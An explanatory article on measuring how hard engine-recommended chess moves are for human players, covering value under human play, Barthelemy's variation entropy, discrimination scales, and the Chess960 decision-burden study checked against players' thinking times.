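# Measuring how hard a recommended action is for people to follow

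## What a chess engine's recommendation assumes

Computer programs recommend actions to people in medicine, programming, finance and many other fields, and in some tasks the program is far better than the person it advises. These tasks often involve a series of decisions. A doctor who starts a treatment has to adjust it later, and an investor who buys a share has to decide when to sell it, so the value of advice about the first step depends on the steps that follow. If the program recommends the action that is best for someone who will make later decisions as well as it would, a weaker user may do worse with that action than with a simpler one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how hard a recommended action is for a given person to follow, and to choose and present advice with that difficulty in mind.

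Most of the evidence comes from chess, a game in which two players, White and Black, take turns moving until one wins or the game ends in a draw. A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. The best engines play far better than the best humans. Much of this research uses evaluations from Stockfish, a free engine maintained by volunteers, as its reference.

### Evaluation, ply and principal variation

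Engines count moves in plies. A ply, or half-move, is one move by one player. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine goes through the available moves, the opponent's replies to each, and the answers to those replies, then gives a number to each position where it stops. In current versions, a neural network produces these numbers. The engine then works back to the current position using a rule called minimax, which keeps the highest number wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is to move. The resulting number is the evaluation of the current position. The moves leading to the position that number came from are the principal variation, which Stockfish's *General terms* describes as the line the engine considers best for both sides.

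No chess engine can examine every line of play. White has 20 possible moves at the start of a game and usually more later, so even at millions of positions per second, a complete search would reach only around eight to ten plies. Stockfish searches deeper by discarding most branches early and following a few much further. At a nominal depth of 50 plies, version 15.1 pursued about 1.5 moves per ply, where the rules typically allow 20 to 40. The evaluation it displays can therefore depend on a position dozens of plies away, reached through a line along which it examined few alternatives.

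Engines traditionally evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. An evaluation of +100 centipawns, also displayed as +1.00, once meant that White's advantage was worth about one extra pawn, and a negative number favoured Black. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results, so +1.00 now means that White wins half the games when Stockfish plays against a copy of itself. The unit shifts as the engine improves. According to the change log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), an update of 1 September 2026 turned what Stockfish had displayed as 78 centipawns into roughly 100, without changing how it plays. Centipawn thresholds from studies that used different versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

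Under minimax, an engine's evaluation is roughly a guaranteed minimum for a player who keeps finding the best move, as far as the engine has calculated correctly. If the opponent leaves the principal variation, the player loses nothing as long as they answer correctly, because the calculation has already allowed for the opponent's strongest reply. The guarantee no longer holds if the player is the one who leaves the variation. The evaluation includes no estimate of how likely the player is to keep finding the best move.

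### Ratings and expected scores

Measuring that likelihood requires a scale for human strength. Chess has ratings, which a federation or website computes from a player's results. The calculation uses the expected score, the average result when a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Under the Elo rules of the international federation, FIDE (2023), a player rated 100 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.64, which rises to 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.92 for a 400-point lead. After each game, the rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. The multiplier is 20 for most established adult players, so a player facing an opponent rated 200 points higher gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, by winning and drops about 5 by losing.

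A rating describes a player relative to a particular pool of opponents. *Chess rating systems*, a help page on the large free chess website Lichess, explains that federations and websites use different formulas, so the same person can have quite different ratings on each. Engines hardly fit on the human scale. Placing Stockfish on it would require a human to get at least a few draws and wins against it, and the gap in strength is now too large for that. The gap is still growing, as Stockfish's release notes for version 19, from September 2026, report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

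With ratings and expected scores in hand, one can ask what an evaluation of +1.00 is worth to different people. Between two copies of Stockfish it means a 50% chance of winning, and since nearly all the remaining games are draws, the expected score is about 0.75. Lichess converts centipawns into human winning chances with a curve based on games between players rated 2300 on the site, who are strong amateurs and better:

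Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

At +100 centipawns the formula gives 59%. It gives 50% for an even position, which in effect counts a draw as half a win, so its output can be read as an expected score. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the blogger jk_182 thought this curve too flat for grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. jk_182 started with about 4,500 recent tournament games and kept those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the other was within 50 points. The best-fitting constant was 0.007545, about twice the formula's, which gives a grandmaster an expected score of about 68% at +100 centipawns.

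So the same advantage yields about 0.75, 0.68 or 0.59 depending on who plays the rest of the game. These figures are rough because the engine versions differ and the grandmasters were playing slow tournament games, while the Lichess curve comes from online play. Some of the difference between the human groups may therefore come from thinking time. The blogger also found that the grandmaster curve overestimated how often even grandmasters won from winning positions at evaluations of +3 and above.

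Each of these curves averages over all positions with the same evaluation, though some are harder to play than others. Barthelemy (2025) starts from this observation in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, noting that similar evaluations can belong to a sequence of obvious moves or to one that demands near-perfect play. Lichess gives the same caveat about its own accuracy scores, explaining that Stockfish can judge whether moves are sound, but "it can't tell us how difficult it is to find them."

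### Value under perfect play and value under human play

Consider an invented case. A club player, a regular amateur of middling strength, has two sensible moves and asks for advice.

| | Value under perfect play | Value under human play |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Move B | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Value under perfect play is the expected result if the player always finds the best move afterwards. Value under human play is the expected result if a player of a given strength, here the club player, continues alone. An engine recommends move A because its value under perfect play is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for move B. Over a hundred such games, however, the club player would score about 45 points with move A and 58 with move B.

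Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, put this distinction in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a situation s under that policy is the average total reward from there on:

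V^π(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

In chess the only reward comes at the end of the game (1, 0.5 or 0), so V^π(s) is the expected score. This is the value under perfect play when π is the best possible policy, and the value under human play when π is the policy of a human at some rating. Narayanan and colleagues estimate the first with Stockfish and the second with a human move model, a neural network trained on human games to predict what a player of a given rating will do.

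Chess has no element of chance, so under literally perfect play every position is a certain win, draw or loss, and a value of 0.70 cannot occur. In practice, "perfect" means "as well as a top engine", and the value reflects how often such play ends in each result. Value under human play depends on the opponent as well as the player. The club player's 0.45 might hold against another club player but be far lower against a grandmaster. Value under human play can also exceed value under perfect play, because a position that is lost against an engine may be promising against someone who is unlikely to see why it is lost.

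The missing 0.25 in move A could come from the difficulty of finding a single follow-up. Suppose everything after move A depends on that follow-up. A player who finds it has an expected score of 0.70, and one who misses it has 0.20. If the club player finds it half the time, the average is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45. After move B the follow-up is easier, and the club player finds it four times in five. Missing it also matters less, because the expected score only falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The average is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58.

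Move A would become the better choice if the club player found the follow-up more often or lost less by missing it. If the player found it four times in five, move A would average 0.60, slightly ahead of move B. If missing it lowered the score by only 0.10, as it does after move B, move A would average 0.65 even if the player found the follow-up only half the time. The better recommendation therefore depends on the player, and a strong enough player should follow the engine's advice.

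Some engines already adjust their forecasts for human players. Lc0 (2023), an engine built on a large neural network, introduced a setting that rescales its predicted chances of a win, draw or loss using both players' ratings, which the user enters. This makes the forecasts more realistic, but the search still runs at full strength and, as the developers note, finds combinations beyond the players' level. The rescaling is based on the two ratings, so it does not test whether this particular club player would find the follow-up to move A.

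### Four things "difficult" can mean

In the worked example, move A was a bad choice because its follow-up was easy to miss and because missing it had severe consequences. The everyday word "difficult" can refer to either of these problems, and to at least two other things.

The best move can be hard for a player to find without help. An engine removes this difficulty by giving the move, but only for one turn. Once the opponent replies, the player must handle the new position alone.

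The follow-up to a recommended move can be hard to carry out. Recapturing is often the most obvious move, but it may commit the player to ten exact defensive moves. Someone who measured only how easily people find the recapture would rate the position as easy.

In some positions, the move that most people would play loses at once. In others, hardly anyone finds the best move, but the next three are almost as good, so missing it does little harm. A count of how often people miss the best move doesn't distinguish between these cases, although people need a warning only in the first.

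Finally, the reason for a move can be hard to understand. A player may copy a quiet engine move and win without trouble, but have no idea what the move was for. That player has learned little for the next game and may not trust similar advice when it looks odd.

Researchers have proposed measures that capture different parts of this difficulty. Barthelemy's variation entropy scores how hard it is to find every best move along a principal variation. A human move model estimates how likely players of a given rating are to choose each move, but does not by itself measure how much a wrong move worsens the position. Value under human play combines the difficulty of the follow-up and the damage from errors in a single number, so it cannot show which of the two is responsible for a low value. It also doesn't measure what the player understands. A position can be hard on one of these measures and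 easy on another without either being wrong.

### Why researchers use chess

To compare value under perfect play with value under human play, a researcher needs a good approximation of each, and few activities offer both. Chess has engines that approximate perfect play and a large record of human games. The Lichess database contains more than 7 billion games and grows by about 100 million a month, according to the introduction to *Aix*, a tool for searching it. Players of nearly every strength appear in it. Narayanan and colleagues, for example, drew their training positions from games by people rated between 400 and 2800. Researchers can therefore compare how the same kind of position turns out for beginners and for masters.

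Many of these records include more than the moves. In *tournament chess games*, a public dataset, the entry for the first game of the 2020 women's world championship match gives an engine evaluation of 0.25 after White's opening move and shows 1 hour, 30 minutes and 43 seconds left on White's clock. Researchers can use successive clock readings to calculate how long a player thought about each move, then check any formula meant to measure difficulty against those times. Lichess also publishes chess puzzles, which it rates based on people's attempts to solve them.

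Chess players see the whole board, know the rules exactly and agree on what counts as winning. Other decisions lack much of this clarity. A patient and a doctor, for example, may want different things from a treatment and learn only years later whether it worked. Outside games, there is seldom a superhuman reference to check advice against or a record of millions of people facing comparable choices. Narayanan and colleagues list the abundance of data and the strength of the engines among the limits of their study, and add that people in practice may ignore a recommendation or follow only part of it. Chess also has an opponent looking for the most awkward reply, a complication that many other tasks lack.

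## The entropy of an engine's best line

Barthelemy, a physicist at Université Paris-Saclay, proposed variation entropy to distinguish lines that have the same evaluation but are not equally hard to follow. Anyone with a chess engine can compute it for any position, because its only inputs are the engine's evaluations and one number for the player's strength.

### From gaps to bits

The calculation begins with the gap, the difference in evaluation between the best and second-best moves. Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, illustrate it with two positions from one amateur game. In the first, White's two best moves are both worth +37 centipawns, so the gap is 0. In the second, White's best move, a rook check that also attacks the black queen, is worth +296 and the next best is worth −411, so the gap is 707.

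Barthelemy assumes that the player chooses between these two moves only, and that the chance of choosing the better one is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / scale))

This is the logit formula, a standard way to model people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. The discrimination scale, also in centipawns, represents the player's strength. It is the gap at which the player starts to tell the two moves apart, so strong players have a small scale. The value of p is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.73 when the gap equals the scale, and above 0.99 when the gap is five times the scale.

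To follow a line of n plies, the player has to choose correctly n times. Barthelemy multiplies the chances together and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the result:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

S = −log₂(P)

S is the variation entropy, in bits. Each additional bit halves the chance of finding the whole line, so 1 bit means 50%, 2 bits 25% and 3 bits 12.5%. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, to which each ply contributes log₂(1 + exp(−gap / scale)) bits. This contribution is close to 0 when the gap is far larger than the scale and almost 1 when it is far smaller, so the total for n plies ranges from near 0 to near n. Barthelemy used lines of eight plies, or four moves by each side, so the scores run from 0 to 8.

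"Entropy" is slightly misleading here because in information theory it usually means the average uncertainty over all possible outcomes of a choice. For a single ply whose gap equals the scale, that average is 0.84 bits, while Barthelemy's formula gives 0.45 because it covers only the outcome in which the player finds the best move. Barthelemy (2025) draws this distinction in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, a follow-up on a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, and describes the score there as the information needed to resolve the ambiguity between the two moves.

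### A line of eight plies

Take an invented line with gaps of 300, 5, 150, 20, 400, 10, 60 and 30 centipawns. Barthelemy uses a scale of 10 for experts and 100 for beginners, which gives these results:

| Ply | Gap | Expert: chance of best move | Expert: bits | Beginner: chance of best move | Beginner: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | >99% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 5 | 62% | 0.68 | 51% | 0.96 |
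| 3 | 150 | >99% | 0.00 | 82% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 20 | 88% | 0.18 | 55% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 400 | >99% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.03 |
| 6 | 10 | 73% | 0.45 | 52% | 0.93 |
| 7 | 60 | >99% | 0.00 | 65% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 30 | 95% | 0.07 | 57% | 0.80 |
| Whole line | | 38% | 1.4 | 4% | 4.6 |

The expert has a 38% chance of finding every move and the beginner a 4% chance. An intermediate player, for whom Barthelemy uses a scale of 50, would score 3.6 bits, or an 8% chance. The four plies with gaps of 30 or less contribute nearly all of the expert's 1.4 bits and 3.6 of the beginner's 4.6.

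In this line, those four plies all belong to the opponent. The first player's moves have gaps of 300, 150, 400 and 60, and the chance of finding all four is 49% for a beginner and above 99% for an expert. Barthelemy counts both sides' moves because the score describes the work of visualising a line in advance, which includes working out the opponent's best replies. Someone who only wants to know whether they can follow a recommendation needs a different count, because the opponent's mistakes do not hurt them if they answer correctly. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, calls the measure symmetric between the two sides, meaning that a high score does not show which one has the harder task.

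Multiplying the chances also treats each choice as independent. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, make the same assumption in their model of human play but acknowledge that a real player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Suppose two moves in a line make sense only together, and half of all players see the idea. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of finding both moves, but the true figure is nearer 50%.

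### Where the discrimination scale comes from

For a given line, the formula distinguishes beginners from experts only by the scale. Barthelemy estimated its values from the work of Chacoma and Billoni, who used Stockfish 16 to analyse 3,000 games from the World and European championships of 2019 to 2022 and another 3,000 between Lichess players with an average rating below 1500. In both groups, players found the best move more often when the gap was larger, and the frequency rose faster among the championship players. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 when the gap equals the scale, so a group's scale can be estimated as the gap at which its players find the best move about 73% of the time. Barthelemy's estimates were on the order of 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. The value of 50 for intermediate players is simply a point between the two.

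In the follow-up, Barthelemy tied the scale to players' ratings. The scale is 100 for players rated below 1400 and 10 for those rated above 2400. It falls linearly in between, so a player rated 1900 gets a scale of 55.

These values are all rough. Chacoma and Billoni measured how often people found the best of all their legal moves, about 30 on average, but the formula is for a choice between two. Someone choosing among 30 moves will find the best one less often than someone choosing between two, and will need a larger gap to reach 73%. The scales may therefore be too large.

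Regan and Haworth fitted a comparable parameter, which they call sensitivity, directly to tournament players' choices among nearly all their legal moves. In games from 2006 to 2009, sensitivity was about 8 centipawns for players rated 2700 and 16.5 for players rated 1600, a twofold difference. Barthelemy's rule gives 10 and 82, an eightfold difference. The two parameters are not interchangeable, because Regan and Haworth's curve has a different shape and a second parameter for how consistently players avoid poor moves. Still, the players' behaviour differed less than an eightfold ratio might suggest. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's first move 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those rated 1600.

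### The World Rapid Championship games

Barthelemy applied the score to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the World Rapid Chess Championship in Samarkand in December 2023. Stockfish 16 searched the positions to depths of 20 to 30 plies. Barthelemy then calculated the entropy of the next eight plies with each of the three scales, and treated anything above 4 bits as hard. A line reaches 4 bits if, for example, four of its moves are forced and each of the other four is a choice between two equally likely moves, which gives 16 possible paths.

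With the beginner scale, the average stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. That corresponds to a typical chance of 55% to 59% per move, only a little better than guessing between the two candidates. The intermediate average started slightly lower, fell, and rose again towards the end. The expert average started around 4 bits, fell during the middle of the game, and rose after about ply 100. The games averaged about 95 plies, so this late rise comes only from the longer ones.

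Barthelemy also compared entropy with evaluation. About 64% of the positions were within 100 centipawns of equality. On the expert scale, lines above 4 bits were common in these balanced positions and much rarer where one side had a clear advantage. Their frequency peaked sharply near an evaluation of zero. On the other two scales, they were common almost everywhere between −400 and +400 centipawns. The expert peak remained when Barthelemy raised the scale to about 30, and the general pattern was similar across several popular openings.

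Barthelemy concludes from this that most players other than experts struggle with high-entropy variations, especially within 100 centipawns of equality. The curves fit the second part poorly, because the expert curve peaks near equality while the beginner and intermediate curves are fairly flat.

### Beginners without beginners' games

The three curves describe the same positions from an elite tournament, in which no beginners played, and differ only in the scale used. For any gap above zero, the formula gives more bits when the scale is larger, so the beginner curve had to lie above the intermediate curve, and the intermediate above the expert, whatever the games contained. Barthelemy remarks that experts quickly reduce the complexity of the positions they face, but the data include no beginners' games for comparison.

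Beginners' own games would probably have produced lower scores at the same scale. Chacoma and Billoni found that gaps are larger on average in games between weaker players than in elite games, and up to four times the elite average in simulated games of random moves. They suggest that strong players aim for positions with small gaps because opponents make more mistakes there. Elite games would then have unusually many small gaps, and so high entropy. The size of the effect is unknown, because only the first gap in each line comes from the game itself and the other seven come from the engine's continuation.

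The shapes of the curves are more informative than their order. On a beginner scale of 100, any gap below about 20 centipawns between the engine's first and second choices produces almost a full bit of entropy, which blurs differences that a scale of 10 picks up. The expert peak near equality therefore shows that these two choices are often only a few centipawns apart in balanced elite games.

### Two moves out of thirty

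Barthelemy starts from the general logit formula, which covers every legal move, and then restricts it to the top two. This limits each ply to at most 1 bit. If five moves are equally good, a player who can't distinguish them has a 20% chance of choosing the one the engine lists first, which corresponds to 2.3 bits. The two-move formula gives 1 bit, the same as if only two moves were playable.

*London Calling* (2018), a blog post that develops Regan and Haworth's model, gives an idea of how much this leaves out. It covers the 168 official games of an 1883 London tournament. In 10,289 positions, the players chose the engine's first move 47% of the time and its second 17%. They played something else in more than a third.

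The post also tests the version of the logit formula that includes every move. After the author adjusted it to match exactly how often players chose the best move, it predicted that they would choose the second-best move 13.8% of the time and lose an average of 0.145 pawns per move. The actual figures were 16.85% and 0.270. Adding a second parameter corrected the average loss but lowered the prediction for the second-best move to 10.9%. Only a different kind of formula, which uses the logarithm of a logarithm, came close on both.

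The underestimate of costly errors can make variation entropy too low. At the expert scale, the predicted chance of overlooking a move that is 100 centipawns better than the alternative is about 1 in 22,000, so a line whose gaps are all large scores close to 0 bits. Real experts would sometimes go wrong in such a line. The 1883 players made errors of at least 100 centipawns on about 3% of their moves. Today's champions are stronger, but in the championship games Chacoma and Billoni studied, even the eventual winners found the best move only somewhat more than 90% of the time when the gap was above average.

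### Four bits and the limits of memory

Barthelemy bases the 4-bit threshold on the argument that a player calculating a line has to keep the rejected alternatives in working memory, and that 16 equally likely outcomes, or 4 bits, are still manageable. Barthelemy also claims that people are most comfortable with 2 to 3 bits, citing a 1956 paper on human information processing by the psychologist George Miller.

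Miller's figures come from a much simpler task. In the experiments he reviewed, people heard a tone, tasted a salt solution or looked at a mark on a line, and had to identify which of a known set it was. Listeners did not confuse two or three pitches but often made mistakes with five or more. However many pitches the experimenters added, the answers conveyed about 2.5 bits, enough to separate about six pitches. The average over several senses was 2.6 bits. This limit applies to identifying a single stimulus that varies in one respect. When tones varied in six respects at once, the figure rose to 7.2 bits. None of these experiments asked people to make a series of decisions, as chess players do, or measured how comfortable they felt.

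Miller also discussed memory, where the evidence counts against a limit in bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry about 9 bits in total, but they could also repeat about five words, which carried around 50. Miller concluded that immediate memory depends on the number of items, or "chunks", largely regardless of how much information each contains. One experimenter could repeat about 40 binary digits after learning to group them into larger units. Similarly, a chess player who recognises a series of exchanges as one familiar pattern may have little to remember, even if the line contains many bits.

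The threshold doesn't need this justification. Above 4 bits, the formula gives the player less than a 1 in 16 chance of finding the whole line, and someone could reasonably call that hard. But the cut-off is then a convention, and moving it changes the results. With a threshold of 4 bits, the worked line is hard for the beginner and manageable for the intermediate player. A threshold of 3 makes it hard for both, and a threshold of 5 makes it manageable for both.

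### Hard to identify but cheap to miss

A small gap makes the best move hard to identify, but the second-best move is then nearly as good. In the worked line, the beginner has a 49% chance of missing the best move at the 5-centipawn gap, for an average loss of about 2 centipawns. At the 150-centipawn gap, the chance is only 18%, but the average loss is about 27 centipawns. Even so, the ply with the 5-centipawn gap contributes 0.96 bits, while the ply with the 150-centipawn gap contributes only 0.29. Chacoma and Billoni describe positions with small gaps as "not very decisive", yet they score as the hardest under variation entropy.

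An extreme case is a dead draw, such as a blocked position in which neither side can make progress and every sensible move keeps the evaluation at 0.00. Every gap is zero, so the line scores the full 8 bits at any scale. A beginner and a grandmaster would each have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the engine's choices, yet both would draw without effort. Such endings might explain part of the rise in entropy after ply 100. Including all legal moves in the formula would make the problem worse, since positions with many equally good moves would score even higher.

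The reverse case is more serious for someone taking advice, such as the club player choosing between moves A and B. Missing the follow-up to move A lowered the expected score from 0.70 to 0.20, a gap of about 600 centipawns on Lichess's conversion curve. By the logit formula with the intermediate scale of 50, the club player is almost certain to find that follow-up, so it adds almost 0 bits. Missing the follow-up to move B lowered the expected score only from 0.60 to 0.50, or about 110 centipawns. The formula gives the club player a 90% chance of finding that follow-up, which adds 0.15 bits. Variation entropy therefore ranks the follow-up to A as easier, although the club player found it 50% of the time and the follow-up to B 80% of the time.

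This happens because the formula calculates the chance of missing a move from how much missing it would hurt the player's position. It treats more harmful mistakes as less likely, so it cannot represent a move that is both harmful to miss and easy to miss. Averaged over thousands of positions, people do find the best move more often when the gap is large. But this relationship can fail badly in a single position, for instance when the only good move looks unnatural. The gap is also not the only thing that affects players' choices. According to *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of research on Lichess games, people tend to choose simpler moves over equally valuable but more complex ones.

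The centipawn is another source of distortion. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite players in the age of engines, points out that losing 200 centipawns is a serious blunder in a balanced position but makes little difference once the game is decided. With a fixed scale of 10, the expert is nearly certain to find the better move in both situations. Regan and Haworth found that human errors, measured in raw centipawns, grow with the size of the advantage, so they compressed the evaluations to correct for this. On their compressed scale, a fall from +2 pawns to 0 counts as 1.10, while a fall from +6 to +4 counts as 0.34. A similar correction to variation entropy would raise the expert's scores in lopsided positions and probably flatten the peak near equality.

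### What the score is good for

Much of this criticism concerns what the score implies about people. In the follow-up, Barthelemy makes the narrower claim that the score describes how sharply the best moves along a line stand out from their alternatives, and does not intend it to model human limits. On that reading, it doesn't matter that the games came from an elite tournament or that the threshold has little support in psychology. But then the score no longer shows that beginners cannot follow an engine's recommendations, which was the original paper's main conclusion.

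Some evidence also suggests that the score tracks something people experience. Besides the link between gaps and accuracy, the follow-up found that players tend to think longer in positions with higher scores. Long thought over two nearly equal moves may be wasted, but it still takes effort and, in a timed game, uses up time on the clock. The score also suits a player who wants to reproduce an engine's line exactly, perhaps to memorise an opening, since any departure then counts as a miss even if it loses only a few centipawns.

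The greatest practical advantage of variation entropy is that it needs little data. It requires only the values of the two best options at each step and a rough guess at the scale, whereas a human move model requires millions of games. Barthelemy suggests that the same approach could work wherever the best actions can be evaluated, including in Go and other games.

Barthelemy recommends that engines adapt their display to the player by showing how complex the line behind an evaluation is and by giving beginners and intermediate players simpler recommendations. Barthelemy argues that engine evaluations "often have limited practical value for human players" because the moves behind them may be beyond the player's ability. An engine could, for example, show +1.00 together with the entropy of the worked line, which is 1.4 bits for an expert and 4.6 bits for a beginner. Barthelemy did not build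 such a display or test one on players. With the measure in its present form, the display would raise false alarms in dead draws and give no warning about the follow-up to move A.

An entropy value in bits also doesn't give the player a reason for the move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), which cites Barthelemy on the gap between engines' strength and human understanding, tries to explain in ordinary language why an engine prefers one move to another. It tested eight large language models, four of them frontier systems, and found that their explanations often relied on surface features of the position rather than on chess ideas that carry over to other lines.

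## Decision burden in 960 starting positions, checked against thinking time

Variation entropy originally added both players' choices into one total, and Barthelemy had not compared it with anything human players did. The December 2025 follow-up scores each side separately and compares the scores with how long players thought. It uses Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, identical for both sides and usually drawn at random. Play then follows the normal rules, but players have to think from the first move instead of repeating a memorised opening.

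### A separate total for each side

From each starting position, Stockfish plays out a line of ten moves by each side. Every move adds bits according to the same two-move formula as before, with the discrimination scale fixed at 10 centipawns. Barthelemy adds the bits from White's moves to get S_W and those from Black's moves to get S_B, then defines a total burden and an asymmetry:

S_tot = S_W + S_B

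A = S_B − S_W

A positive asymmetry means Black has the harder choices. The invented eight-ply line from the previous section has an asymmetry of about +1.4 at the expert scale if White moves first.

The split shows someone taking advice the burden of their own moves alone. In the study's first version, the standard starting position averaged 4.29 bits for White and 4.97 for Black, equivalent to about a 1 in 20 chance that White finds all ten best moves and a 1 in 31 chance that Black does. Both figures still assume that the opponent follows the engine's line. Any other reply leads to a new position with its own burden.

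### Burden and evaluation across the 960 positions

In the revised version of the study, the total burden ranges from 2.6 to 17.2 bits. By the formula, the chance of finding all 20 best moves is about 1 in 6 from the least demanding position and 1 in 150,000 from the most demanding. The asymmetry ranges from about −4.5 to +4.2 bits and averages −0.26, so White has slightly harder choices overall. At −4.5 bits, White is about 23 times less likely than Black to play the whole line correctly.

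Evaluations vary much less. White is ahead by 0.33 pawns on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The correlation between evaluation and asymmetry is about 0.15, so one accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in the other. An engine's evaluation of a starting position is therefore almost no help in predicting which player will have the harder choices.

The standard position has a total burden of 11.2 bits. Position 524, which is the same except that each knight is swapped with the bishop beside it, has the maximum of 17.2 bits. Stockfish rates position 524 as slightly closer to equal, but by the formula, players are 64 times less likely to find its full line than the standard position's.

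The 6 extra bits don't necessarily make position 524 harder to play well. If all 20 gaps between the engine's first and second choices in a line were the same size, a total of 17.2 bits would mean gaps of about 2 centipawns, and 11.2 bits would mean gaps of between 7 and 8. The least demanding position, at 2.6 bits, would have gaps of about 24. Real gaps vary, but a very high total requires most of them to be very small, so someone who kept playing the second-best move from position 524 might lose very little.

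### Search depth and chance

The ranking of individual positions is fragile. Colodro (2026), in *Quantifying complexity in Chess960*, a report for the chess news site ChessBase, described the first version of the study, in which position 226 had the highest burden. By the revised version, position 524 had replaced it and several other figures had moved:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
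| Range of total burden | 4.9 to 15.0 bits | 2.6 to 17.2 bits |
| Range of asymmetry | −2.5 to +1.8 bits | −4.5 to +4.2 bits |
| Most demanding position | 226 | 524 |
| Total burden of the standard position | 9.3 bits | 11.2 bits |
| Asymmetry of the standard position | Higher than in 91% of positions | Near average |

Colodro's article reported that Black tends to face moderately harder decisions in standard chess than in most other starting positions, but this finding no longer appears in the revision.

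A deeper search can shift evaluations by a few centipawns, which is enough to affect the score when the scale is 10. A gap that grows from 5 to 15 centipawns, for example, counts for 0.29 bits instead of 0.68. A deeper search can also change which move ranks first, which changes the rest of the line. The broad averages seem steadier than the extremes. In the first version, going from a depth of 14 plies to 20 changed the standard position's asymmetry only from +0.69 to +0.65 bits, and the average over all positions from −0.25 to −0.37. Barthelemy acknowledges that both the depth and the number of games influence which positions are extreme, and presents those positions mainly as illustrations.

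Chance is probably as large a problem as depth. The first version averaged five engine games per position, and the asymmetry of games from the same position typically had a standard deviation of about 1.4 bits, so each average is uncertain by about 1.4 / √5, or 0.6 bits. In the depth-20 run, the averages for different positions had a standard deviation of only 0.74 bits, so much of the apparent difference between positions could be luck. Luck is likely to have affected the positions at the very top and bottom of the list of 960 the most. The same noise would weaken any real correlation with evaluation, so 0.15 may be an underestimate.

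Barthelemy suggests that tournament organisers could exclude lopsided positions or choose balanced ones instead of drawing at random. The first version's best candidate was position 198, with an evaluation of +0.03 pawns and an asymmetry of −0.03 bits. But the standard deviation of that asymmetry across five games was 1.68 bits, so organisers would need many more games before relying on the position's balance.

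### One score for every player

Barthelemy previously treated the score as a proxy for the mental load on a player of a given strength, but in the follow-up presents it as a property of the position that does not depend on who is playing.

The gaps in a line are the same for everyone, but the number of bits depends on the scale, which is smaller for stronger players. Suppose one position leads to two choices with gaps of 0 and 100 centipawns, and another leads to two choices with gaps of 15 each. At a scale of 10, which represents an expert, the first position scores 1.00 bits and the second 0.58, so the first is harder. At a scale of 100, which represents a beginner, they score 1.45 and 1.79, so the second is harder. A ranking of all 960 positions at a scale of 10 therefore shows how hard the positions are for experts, and might look quite different for club players.

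Barthelemy's comparison with thinking time, however, uses the rule that ties the scale to a player's rating. This is sensible for a test on people, but it makes the score depend on the player's strength, which the same study says it does not.

### Does thinking time follow the score?

Barthelemy first compared the gap with the time experts spent on each of about 3,300 moves from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Experts thought longest when the gap was around 10 centipawns, which is also the scale Barthelemy assigns to them. Barthelemy then compared the full score with thinking time over 70,150 moves. Players tended to take longer as the score rose, with some exceptions that Barthelemy attributes to memorised openings.

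The peak at 10 centipawns supports the choice of scale but fits the score itself less well. Under the formula, a choice adds the most bits when the gap is zero, so if thinking time simply followed the bits, it would be longest there. A different quantity does peak in the right place. The average loss from guessing between the two moves is the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly:

average loss = gap / (1 + exp(gap / scale))

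This loss is zero when the moves are equal, because a wrong choice loses nothing, and close to zero when the gap is so large that the player rarely chooses wrongly. At a scale of 10, it is largest at a gap of about 13 centipawns. Players may therefore think longest when the choice is unclear and also matters. The match is only suggestive, since the sample is small and the loss at the peak is under 3 centipawns, too little for anyone to notice during a game.

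A much larger dataset confirms that players generally think longer when the gap is small. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined 80,359 moves from 1,592 slow tournament games between players rated at least 2500. They compared moves by the same player within the same game, controlling for the move number and which side stood better. They estimated that players spent about 38 seconds less on a move when the gap was a full pawn than when it was zero. But their more detailed breakdown groups all gaps below about 10 centipawns together, so it cannot show whether thinking time drops again as the gap approaches zero.

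Comparing moves within a game also removes a possible distortion in the test of the full score. Weaker players get higher scores for the same gaps. If they also took longer over their moves, thinking time could rise with the score in a sample of players of mixed strength, even if no individual player slowed down in high-scoring positions.

Barthelemy's explanation for the exceptions is plausible. *An entropic barriers diffusion theory of decision-making in multiple alternative tasks*, which covers more than 15 million five-minute online games, also found that players moved faster at the start and attributed this to standard openings. Sunde and colleagues left out each player's first 15 moves for the same reason. But the Chess960 study scores this early phase, so memory affects thinking times most on the moves where the score most needs testing. Thinking times from Chess960 games would make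 a cleaner test, because players could rarely rely on a memorised opening.

### What a long think can mean

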